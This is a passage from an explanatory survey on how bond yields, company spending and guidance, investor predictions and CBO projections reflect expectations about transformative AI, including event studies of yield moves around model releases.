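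| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The rate depends far more on the date than on whether AI turns out well. Varying the chance of extinction from 0 to 100% only moved the rate for the 45% case from 5.8% to 6.3%.

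Chow and colleagues offer two explanations for the low yields. Investors may be right that transformative AI is unlikely in the next thirty to fifty years, or they may be wrong, in which case bonds are overpriced and anyone who recognises this can profit by betting against them. They estimate that a three-point rise in long-term rates would take about $1 trillion off the value of US government debt. They lean towards the first explanation because they doubt that professional investors would overlook so much money.

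Bond yields are much stronger evidence against very early dates than against a moderate chance of transformative AI. A rise of 6.5 or 13 percentage points would be impossible to miss, since real rates in the data never went above 5%. But a 20% chance by 2043 adds only 1.1 points, which nobody could distinguish from other movements in yields. The thirty-year real yield rose by two points in 2022 alone, probably because of inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy.

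By 2026, the gap between bond investors' and AI forecasters' expectations had become harder to explain. The model implies that real yields would be well above 10% if bond investors shared the AI 2027 team's latest odds of white-collar work being automated before 2028 and expected the economy to change as fast as the technology. Yields were nowhere near that level in March 2026, when Halperin discussed in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet visible in interest rates.

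### Do real rates follow expected growth?

The formula is only useful if interest rates respond to expected growth. Earlier studies often found a weak link or none. Chow and colleagues blame poor measurement, because most researchers used ordinary bonds and estimated expected inflation from past inflation. Chow's team instead used inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries and professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries, and subtracted an estimate of each government's default risk.

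When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast for a country by one point, its real interest rate tended to rise by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53. That average is an estimate of $c$, the risk aversion term. With $c=0.53$, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% adds about 4 points to the real rate, half as much as in the worked example.

Real interest rates are linked to expected growth, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates. The data also contain nothing like transformative AI. To limit noise, Chow and colleagues dropped cases where the growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys, so an eight-point jump is at least sixteen times as large as any change they kept.

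For extinction risk, the evidence comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both results support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But someone with Huntington's disease knows the diagnosis is accurate, while most bond investors have probably never tried to estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone.

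### Objections to the premises

Fast growth might not make people want to save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. An extra dollar soon loses its value if growth means more of the same goods, but may stay as valuable as ever if growth means new ones. For example, someone who expects doctors in 2045 to sell twenty extra years of healthy life has an excellent reason to save. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. They say the link could also break if people care only about being richer than their neighbours, because growth that lifts everyone would leave the value of an extra dollar unchanged. In both cases, extinction risk would still raise rates.

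The gains might also go to a small minority, leaving everyone else with good reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that investors influence asset prices in proportion to their wealth, so the newly rich would dominate the bond market. They add that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit most of the economy.

Two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca reach opposite results about how AI affects interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that richer households will control more of the AI systems that replace workers. In its model, households compete for wealth, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16% before transformative AI arrives. His 2026 paper, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), uses a model of asset prices that allows for differences between households.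 In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Both models are reasonable, so low interest rates are weak evidence about what investors expect from AI.

Unlike extinction, a war or an economic collapse leaves survivors who badly need their savings, so fear of such events makes people save more and lowers interest rates. If investors worry mainly about AI disasters that people survive, their worry lowers rates, which is the opposite of the effect in the formula.

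The fourth premise, that investors foresee what will happen, has some support. In 1954, after the first hydrogen bomb tests became public, the economist Armen Alchian used a 461% jump in the share price of lithium producers to work out that the bombs contained lithium. But those investors could expect to profit quickly. Someone who bets on higher interest rates because she expects transformative AI in 2040 may wait years for other investors to agree with her, and she will never profit if AI suddenly kills everyone before they do.

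Chow and colleagues suggest that such a person could borrow instead. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, a $10 loan at zero interest costs her only $5 on average. Few people are likely to act on that reasoning, since a borrower who survives still owes the full $10.

### What yields did when companies released new models

The level of yields depends on too many things to isolate the effect of AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how yields change around AI news. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi chose government bonds because their payments don't depend on the profits of AI companies. If yields move when a new model comes out, investors may have changed their expectations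 for the whole economy.

Yields fell, although the formula implies they should rise if AI progress brings fast growth or extinction closer. The average decline exceeded ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and lasted about six weeks after the release. It began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers often have early access.

Release dates came so close together in 2025 that the periods around them overlap. If a trading day comes five days after one release and three days before another, Andrews and Farboodi treat that day's change in yields as the sum of the two effects. They estimate each effect from all the releases together.

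They also split the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier or later in the surrounding weeks. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group and was small and statistically insignificant in the second.

The Metaculus date also drifts later as time passes, so some of the 13 releases may have been neutral. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose on average around both groups of releases, by 1.3 points and 0.5 points. This could explain why yields didn't rise around the supposedly disappointing releases.

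### Could chance or other news explain the declines?

Thirty events is a small sample, and bond yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI, so Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test. They drew 5,000 sets of fake release dates, each with as many dates per year as the real set, and repeated the analysis on each one. If many of the fake sets had produced a decline as large as the real one, chance would be a good explanation for it.

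They also ran a time-shift test, which keeps the real release dates but shifts the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This preserves any pattern in the releases, such as one company's launch prompting a rival to hurry its own. The table gives the probability of results at least as extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for the many maturities tested.

| Releases | Trading days before and after | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
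|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| 17 with an earlier general-AI date | 15 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 17 with an earlier general-AI date | 30 | 4.0% | 12.0% |

There is good evidence that yields fell over the shorter period, but weaker evidence that the decline lasted six weeks. A clear result in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, but Andrews and Farboodi also tested directly whether yields fell more when the general-AI date moved further forward. Over the shorter period they did, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 for ten-year Treasury bonds and 0.6 for ten-year TIPS. Over the longer period the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

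They also checked other explanations. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and a bank failure can easily move bond yields. Leaving out any one release made little difference. Leaving out two or three didn't change the direction of the result, but some combinations made it statistically insignificant. At long maturities, the decline around the 17 releases also remained when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they drew the fake dates from central bank meetings, technology conferences, economic data releases or Treasury auctions.

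The stock market results fit less well. Neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for AI companies, showed a clear pattern around the releases. If the releases were big enough news to change people's view of the whole economy, Nvidia's shares might be expected to react, but they swing so widely from day to day that a modest reaction would be hard to detect.

The study first appeared in July 2025 as Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025). By September it had its present title and covered releases in 2023 and 2024. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the title's question with "No", because the abstract linked falling yields to lower expected growth or a lower chance of extreme outcomes. The 2026 version adds 16 release dates from 2025. It still finds that yields fall, but concludes that investors do take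 transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the price of bonds that have nothing to do with AI.

### Rival explanations of the fall

Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the average release lowered real interest rates on lending more than ten years ahead by 0.098 percentage points. The simplest explanation uses the same formula as Chow and colleagues. With risk aversion of 2, the drop could mean that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or that they lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that bond payments no longer matter) by 0.098 percentage points. Greater uncertainty about growth would also lower rates, and by more at longer horizons, but Andrews and Farboodi found no sign of that.

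These changes are implausibly large when added up over 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, for example from 2% to about 0.5%. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, so it must have been at least 2.93% before ChatGPT came out, unless other news raised it between releases. A yearly chance of 2.93% amounts to 59% over 30 years, and it is hard to believe that bond investors thought an extreme outcome was that likely in 2022.

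The prices of ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS also count against the second version. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability should move their prices by the same proportion. But at long maturities, ordinary bonds gained more than TIPS.

Yields may also fall because the gains from AI are shared unequally. Suppose a bookkeeper keeps her savings in government bonds and her neighbour owns technology shares. An impressive new AI model makes the neighbour richer and makes the bookkeeper fear for her job. She saves more, which pushes yields down even though both of them now expect the economy to grow faster. Maresca (2026) models this mechanism.

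Yields could also fall if AI makes rich households richer, even if no one becomes poorer. Rich households tend to save a larger share of their income, and some of the extra money would go into safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi credit this account to the economist Ricardo Caballero.

Kung, Lustig and Paron propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes government debt safer. Faster growth raises tax revenue, while most spending depends on the age of the population and on decisions by Congress. They cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending.

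They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the $32.1 trillion value of the debt. They assume that faster growth also raises real interest rates, as Chow and colleagues argue. Without that assumption, the gain would be $2.5 trillion.

They give two figures for how far yields would fall if investors fully priced in the $1.3 trillion gain, 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. The gain is about 4% of the debt's value, which implies a fall of 101 basis points if the debt's average duration (its sensitivity to interest rates) is four years, and 70 if it is nearly six. In the 17 releases they cite from the earlier study, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days. On either figure, investors would need to expect only about 0.01 percentage points more growth per release to produce that fall.

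The argument is weakest on what happens to the extra revenue. In the baseline, the government's expected surpluses over the next thirty years are worth minus $12.5 trillion, so the entire value of the debt depends on surpluses after 2055. Congress could also give the extra revenue away, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this explanation in other prices. If US debt had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but its price showed no clear pattern. This is only a partial test, because Kung, Lustig and Paron expect much of the effect to come through lower inflation. But lower inflation can't explain why yields on inflation-indexed Treasury bonds (TIPS) also fell.

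### Open-weight releases

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Its sample has 24 closed releases and 23 open ones, including models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around releases of closed AI models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones. With both kinds combined, the effect was close to zero. The difference between the two groups held up in most of his checks, but the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from chance. He found no similar difference when he split the releases by the model's quality or by how Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved, and he found none between Chinese and other open models.

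His result makes it harder to treat falling yields as a response to AI progress in general, since open and closed models use much the same technology. But a closed model earns money mainly for its owner, while an open one lets thousands of firms build their own products. If investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, the bookkeeper in the earlier example has less to fear and less reason to save. Firms that want to adapt open models may also borrow to buy computers, which would push interest rates up. Björkegren considers both kinds of explanation but can't test them with so few releases.

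When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still declined around releases that coincided with an earlier forecast date for general AI, but the decline was less statistically significant. This is roughly what one would expect if open releases have the opposite effect on yields.

### Why a yield can't be scored as a forecast

The same yield can reflect very different beliefs about AI. For an investor with impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 1, a real interest rate of 3% is consistent with 2% growth and no risk of extinction, with 1% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction (about 26% over thirty years), or with 4% growth that has a standard deviation of 20%.

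The release studies partly avoid this problem by looking at changes in yields, and they provide fairly good evidence that AI news altered investors' beliefs, but they don't show which beliefs changed. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, nobody will know whether bond investors had given it a 5% or a 40% chance, so researchers won't be able to calculate a Brier or log score. They could still test whether yields fall around releases after December 2025, but that would only test a pattern in the bond market.

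Chow and colleagues would like investors to have contracts that pay out directly on economic growth many years ahead. One could pay $1 if the world economy grows by more than 30% in any year before 2045. Unlike a bond yield, the contract's price could be scored against the outcome, though it would share the drawbacks of other prediction contracts that take years to pay.

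## Statements and spending by companies and investors

The companies that build AI, and the investors who back them, often have inside knowledge of it that most bond investors lack. Some of these investors publish predictions, companies announce targets and estimates of their own results (guidance), and both commit money to projects that pay off only if AI keeps advancing. How far to trust each depends partly on who loses money if it turns out wrong.

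An investor whose published prediction fails usually loses only some reputation. She may gain a lot if people believe her, because founders like well-informed backers and enthusiasm for a technology raises the value of shares she already owns.

Executives who miss their own guidance can lose bonuses and sometimes their jobs, so they have a reason to choose numbers they can reach. But they also want to attract investors, customers and staff, which encourages them to choose bigger numbers.

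Committed spending is the hardest for a company to take back. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay Amazon "at least" $110.0 billion by April 2036, but SpaceXAI "up to" $120.5 billion by 2029. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts the binding commitments at $417 billion or more, and the total at nearly double that when cancellable or planned contracts are included.

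The executives who sign such contracts are mostly risking other people's money. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft lost almost $900 billion in market value after they reported their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's summary of Financial Times reporting, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Some shareholders evidently expected less from the spending than the executives did, though Alphabet's search business had also slowed.

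### Legal protection and risk warnings

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives US companies a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, such as revenue forecasts. Shareholders generally can't win damages over such a statement if the company labelled it as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even if the warnings were poor, shareholders must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false.

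Suppose Meta forecasts spending of $135 billion, warns that chip deliveries may be delayed, and then spends $110 billion. If a shareholder lost money on the news and sued, the suit would probably fail. The safe harbour doesn't cover false claims about the present, such as a claim to have signed a contract that doesn't exist. It also doesn't stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, from bringing its own case.

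It also excludes initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue over a misleading statement or omission in the registration filing without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. A company preparing an IPO therefore has good reason to leave out confident forecasts and list every danger its lawyers can think of.

Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of the 335 pages cover risks, including that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is unusual language for a share sale, but it reveals little about how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is, because a company would have the same legal reason to include the warning whether it put the chance at 0.1% or 20%.

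Anthropic also warns that it doesn't expect revenue to keep growing "at comparable rates", as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports. This forecast of a slowdown rules out almost nothing. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 14.7 times its level a year earlier, and two more years at that rate would take it to about $10 trillion a year, nearly a third of the US economy.

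A more informative claim in the filing is that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, which Zvi reads as the company's core business plan in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The claim suggests that Anthropic takes the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously, as do the precautions it has planned for that stage, but it gives no probability.

### The State of AI Report's record

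Investors seldom check their old predictions in public. The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the venture investor Nathan Benaich, is an exception. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them as hits, partials or misses. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit.

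A breakdown from July 2026, covering the editions up to 2024, shows large differences between subjects.

| Subject | Predictions | Hits | Partials | Misses | Score with partials as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry (products, adoption, company behaviour) | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| Research | 16 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |

The investor did worst on investment, but four predictions are too few to support much of a conclusion. If the eight hits had fallen at random among the 14 industry and investment predictions, investment would have received one or none about 17% of the time.

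The State of AI Report attributes many of its missed predictions to timing. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model. It marked this as a miss a year later, but the prediction later came true.

A 48% hit rate doesn't show whether the team is well calibrated, because the team gave no probabilities with its predictions. If it privately gave each one a 50% chance, it was very well calibrated and its Brier score would be 0.25. If it was 90% sure of each one, it was badly overconfident and its score would be about 0.43. The hit rate also doesn't show whether the team was more confident about the predictions that came true.

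The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions concern unlikely events. This is reasonable, since getting 48% right would be impressive if a typical prediction had a 20% chance of coming true. But nobody wrote down those chances beforehand, and people can easily believe afterwards that the predictions they got right had been unlikely.

Self-grading matters most for the predictions graded as partly correct. The success rate is 48% if all 13 of these partials count as misses and 67% if they all count as hits. Five of the ten predictions for 2025 were partials, so the same choice moves that year's rate from 20% to 70%. One of the five was that opposition to data centres would grow in the United States and affect the 2026 election results. State of AI Report's *Predictions* explains that it earned a partial because the opposition became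 a campaign issue. A strict judge would also have required an effect on the results.

Benaich's team publishes a reason for every grade and keeps the predictions' original wording, so outsiders can regrade them all. He acknowledges conflicts of interest without specifying them, according to *The Year AI Went Industrial*. A list of his holdings would help readers judge which predictions he stood to gain from.

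The nine open predictions for 2027 vary in precision. One is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a leading lab's closed model. Another appears on the State of AI Report's scorecard as "AGI 2027", which will be hard to grade without a definition.

### Spending plans and what followed

Companies' guidance on capital spending, which pays for long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, is easier to check. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how this guidance changed during 2026. The last column gives actual spending from *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish report on the same companies. All figures are in billions of dollars.

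| Company | January plan for 2026 | July plan | October plan | Spent by end of September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 175.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 132.0 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 83.1 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 | 106.0 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 | 496.7 |

If the October plans are about right, the January plans were roughly 12% too low. All four companies set theirs too low, probably because they all underestimated demand for AI.

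The January plans were still more accurate than simple baselines. The same four companies spent $359 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), so a forecast of no change would have been about half the likely total. Spending grew by around 64% in 2025, and a forecast of the same growth for another year would have been about $590 billion, also below that total. But companies' guidance should be more accurate than outsiders' simple rules, since each company decides how much it spends.

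The year's total isn't settled yet. Alphabet must spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its range, after spending $51 billion in the third. Amazon would have to cut its quarterly spending by more than 40% to finish at $220 billion, unless its guidance uses a narrower measure than the published totals. Totals also depend on which spending is counted. Fitzgerald's count includes finance leases (long rentals that work much like purchases) and comes to more than $515 billion for the first nine months, almost $20 billion more than the Turkish count.

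Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity. Someone who looked only at the total could mistake the cut for a sign that Microsoft expected less from AI.

Guidance for 2027 is much vaguer. Executives promise that spending will "increase significantly" or be "meaningfully more", and either phrase could describe an increase of 15% or 60%. Amazon's Andy Jassy gives a numerical but loose forecast for revenue. He believes the company's cloud business can reach $1 trillion a year in five to ten years. From its third-quarter annual rate of about $184 billion, the business would have to grow 40% a year to reach that level in five years, or 18% a year to reach it in ten.

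### A user target and a growth plan

In December 2024, when ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI aimed to reach a billion users over the next year. Sam Altman put the weekly figure at 800 million in October 2025, and OpenAI announced 900 million in February 2026. OpenAI missed the target by between 10% and 20%, but the target was still a good numerical forecast because it was much closer than a forecast of no change.

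Anthropic underestimated its growth. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown about 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter, according to the French site Clubic.

The 80-fold figure is the growth that would result if the pace of a few exceptional months continued for a year. Annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Growth was lower when measured between whole quarters a year apart. Revenue was $376 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to The Business Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, and about $4.7 billion a year later, 12.6 times as much. The second-quarter multiple was 14.7, based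 on the growth rate in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Both multiples beat the plan, but by far less than the 80-fold figure does.

Anthropic's growth then slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, below the 78% or so a quarter needed to grow tenfold in a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion annualized, while tenfold growth from $9 billion would have produced about $38 billion by the middle of that quarter. It was still well ahead of its plan, though by less than in the spring.

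One of these two targets was too ambitious and the other too cautious, and each result reflects one company's luck as well as the industry's progress. Two targets are too few to show that AI companies usually promise too much or too little.

### What $725 billion of spending implies

If a company buys equipment only when it expects a decent return, its spending reveals how much it expects to earn. Suppose the four companies spend $725 billion, which is within their October range, on equipment that lasts five years, and require a return of 10% a year. The equipment must then bring in a yearly amount $A$, calculated in the same way as a mortgage payment:

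$$A=725\times\frac{0.10}{1-1.10^{-5}}\approx 191$$

That is $191 billion a year for five years. If running costs such as electricity and staff equal half of revenue, the companies need about $380 billion of revenue a year to cover this.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Alphabet puts about 65% of its technical spending into servers and networking gear, which it expects to last six years, and the rest into data centres with lives of seven to 40 years. The fourth row applies that split to all four companies and assumes the data centres last 20 years.

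| Assumptions | Needed after running costs, per year | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year life, 10% return, 50% margin | $191 billion | $383 billion |
| Three-year life | $292 billion | $583 billion |
| Four-year life, 15% return | $254 billion | $508 billion |
| Alphabet's mix of assets | $138 billion | $276 billion |
| 30% margin | $191 billion | $638 billion |

The same spending can therefore imply $276 billion or $638 billion of yearly revenue, even before considering what the executives believe about AI. These figures cover only one year's purchases. Under the first row's assumptions, if the companies spend $725 billion every year, they will eventually have five years' worth of equipment in use and need $1.9 trillion of revenue a year.

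Some of that money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capital spending in the third quarter, and the rest includes warehouses. But many other firms are investing in AI too, and Goldman Sachs estimates total AI investment in 2026 at around $1 trillion worldwide.

The required revenue is also an average across possible futures. Executives who are certain of $380 billion would spend the same as executives who see an even chance of $760 billion or nothing, if they don't mind the risk. An observer can't infer from the spending which of these they believe.

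### Insurance and rivalry

A company may also invest in AI as insurance. Imagine a search company deciding whether to spend $100 billion on data centres. If AI transforms search, the data centres will earn profits worth $150 billion today. If it doesn't, the company can rent them out for $40 billion. The investment breaks even when the probability of transformation $p$ satisfies

$$150p+40(1-p)=100$$

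which gives 55%. But if AI does transform search, a company without data centres may also lose $200 billion from its existing business. Avoiding that loss makes the investment worth $350 billion in that case, and the break-even probability falls to 19%. An outsider who overlooks the insurance value would conclude that the executives think transformation is more likely than not, when they may think it has one chance in five.

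Rivalry can inflate spending even when companies agree about the technology. Suppose four companies all believe that AI will create a market worth $500 billion to a single winner, and each thinks it has a 40% chance of winning. Each will spend up to $200 billion, so together they could spend $800 billion. Their chances add up to 160%, so at least some of them are overconfident. An observer who saw them spend $800 billion and assumed it would pay for itself would infer a market worth at least that much, although all four companies expect $500 billion.

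### Growth implied by AI spending

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) draws conclusions about the whole economy from spending by the four companies above and Oracle. It is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

They treat the $155 billion that these companies spent in 2022 as just enough to replace old equipment. If a quarter wears out each year, the companies owned about $620 billion of it. In their model, companies want equipment in proportion to its productivity, so if AI becomes $m$ times as productive they want $m$ times as much. Between 2024 and 2027 they must buy the extra equipment, replace a quarter of the old stock in the first year, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three. Wachter and Wachter set the cost of all this equal to actual and expected spending of $2,452 billion:

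$$620\,(m-1+0.25+0.75m)=2452$$

The solution is about 2.7. For the spending to pay, AI must have become 2.7 times as productive.

Nearly half of the $2,452 billion is their estimate of 2027 spending, and none of the companies had given formal guidance for that year. If spending stayed at the 2026 level, $m$ would be about 2.4, so the result doesn't depend much on that estimate.

On its own, this jump adds about 5 percentage points to economic output by 2030. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates a far smaller effect, with AI raising productivity by about 0.7 points over ten years. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030, which gives a 25% chance of no further jump, 50% of one and 25% of two. With two further jumps, the paper's abstract gives 58 points of extra output by 2030, while its introduction gives about 40.

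Only the 5 points come from the spending data. The rest of the range depends on the 50% assumption, which they chose because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. They support it by citing the wide spread of dates from Metaculus and AI Impacts' survey. The top of their range therefore partly reflects forecasts that other people had already made, so its agreement with them isn't independent evidence for rapid growth. In their model, the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point despite this growth, which would be hard to notice in bond yields.

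Wachter and Wachter accept that executives may be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed, and AI companies could be repeating that mistake. To allow for rivalry, they repeat the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The productivity jump then ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so every company still appears to expect a large one. This helps account for rivalry but not for spending as insurance, because a company protecting its existing business would also spend more than its forecast for AI alone could justify.

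Spending could understate what executives expect as well as overstate it. Cautious managers may invest less than they think worthwhile, and companies that want to keep prices high may limit capacity.

### How a company can make its forecast come true

A company can often make its own forecast come true. If Alphabet is $5 billion short of its spending plan in December, it can bring forward an order for chips, and a lab that has promised a new model by June can release an unfinished one. When such a forecast comes true, it mainly shows that the company controls the outcome. Revenue forecasts are a better test of a company's ability to predict, because customers decide how much to buy.

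Even revenue forecasts can be partly self-fulfilling. According to Zvi, Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors who presumably believed it would grow. That money pays for computing power to train better models and serve more customers, which makes the growth more likely. If investors had doubted the forecast and kept their money, growth would probably have been slower, which would have seemed to confirm their doubts.

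The companies' forecasts also depend on one another. Amazon is building data centres partly because Anthropic has promised to rent them, and Wachter and Wachter's estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending relies in part on those promises. Treating Amazon's spending and Anthropic's commitments as separate signs of confidence in AI therefore partly counts Anthropic's confidence twice.

A company can also delay the development or release of a system it has forecast. Amodei has called for the industry to slow the development of advanced models, and Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less cautious rivals. If a lab predicts that it will have an automated researcher in 2027, builds one on time, and withholds it for a year because it seems dangerous, graders who go by the release date will count the prediction as wrong, even though the lab was right about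 the technology. To score it fairly, they would need to know when the system first worked, and the lab may be the only source for that date.

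## Policy documents and the forecasts inside them

Governments and international bodies also act on expectations about AI progress, and their documents contain forecasts in several forms. An official projection gives a number or a range for a future year. A scenario describes a possible future in words, usually alongside several others and often without a probability. A rule may make sense only if its writers expected certain developments, even though it includes no explicit forecast. Only projections are explicit forecasts that outsiders can score as they stand.

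### How much growth the US budget office expects from AI

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies the US Congress with economic and budget estimates, lists the spread of generative AI as one reason to expect faster productivity growth in its ten-year outlook of February 2026 (CBO, 2026). According to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), CBO assumes that AI adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) in the business sector outside farming. That makes productivity about 1% higher after ten years, close to Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7 points.

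Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy* quotes CBO's reasoning that businesses typically take years to build such technology into their work. The passage concerns applications "currently in production", so CBO's 0.1 points seem to be mainly a forecast of how fast existing products will spread. Someone could accept that forecast and still expect much more from the models of 2029.

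The early evidence fits CBO's number, but it hardly favours that number over the view that AI will automate office work in 2028, because someone who holds that view would also have predicted a small effect by mid-2026. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, find that AI has had only a small effect on productivity across the economy so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

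CBO's forecast of total growth is easy to check against the outcome. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that the economy will grow by between 0.5% and 3.9% in 2026, after inflation. The AI assumption is harder to check against total growth, because that range is 34 times as wide as the yearly boost CBO expects from AI.

A longer period doesn't make CBO's AI assumption much easier to test. CBO gives a two-thirds chance that growth before adjusting for inflation will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. In the most extreme scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI adds a further percentage point a year to economic growth. Adding that point to the 3.9% midpoint of CBO's range gives 4.9%, which is still inside the range. CBO's AI assumption could therefore be too low by a factor of eleven without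 pushing growth outside the range. Nobody will observe how fast the economy would have grown without AI, so even if the growth forecast is accurate, we won't know whether the AI part was right.

Readers also can't tell from the 0.1-point figure how likely CBO thinks a much larger effect is. In a January report on the same forecast, CBO (2026) explains that it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law. Suppose an economist sees an 80% chance that AI adds 0.1 points a year and a 20% chance that it adds 3 points. Her median forecast is 0.1 points, while her average is 0.68. If CBO's "middle" is close to a median, it could forecast 0.1 points and still see a sizeable chance of an economic upheaval.

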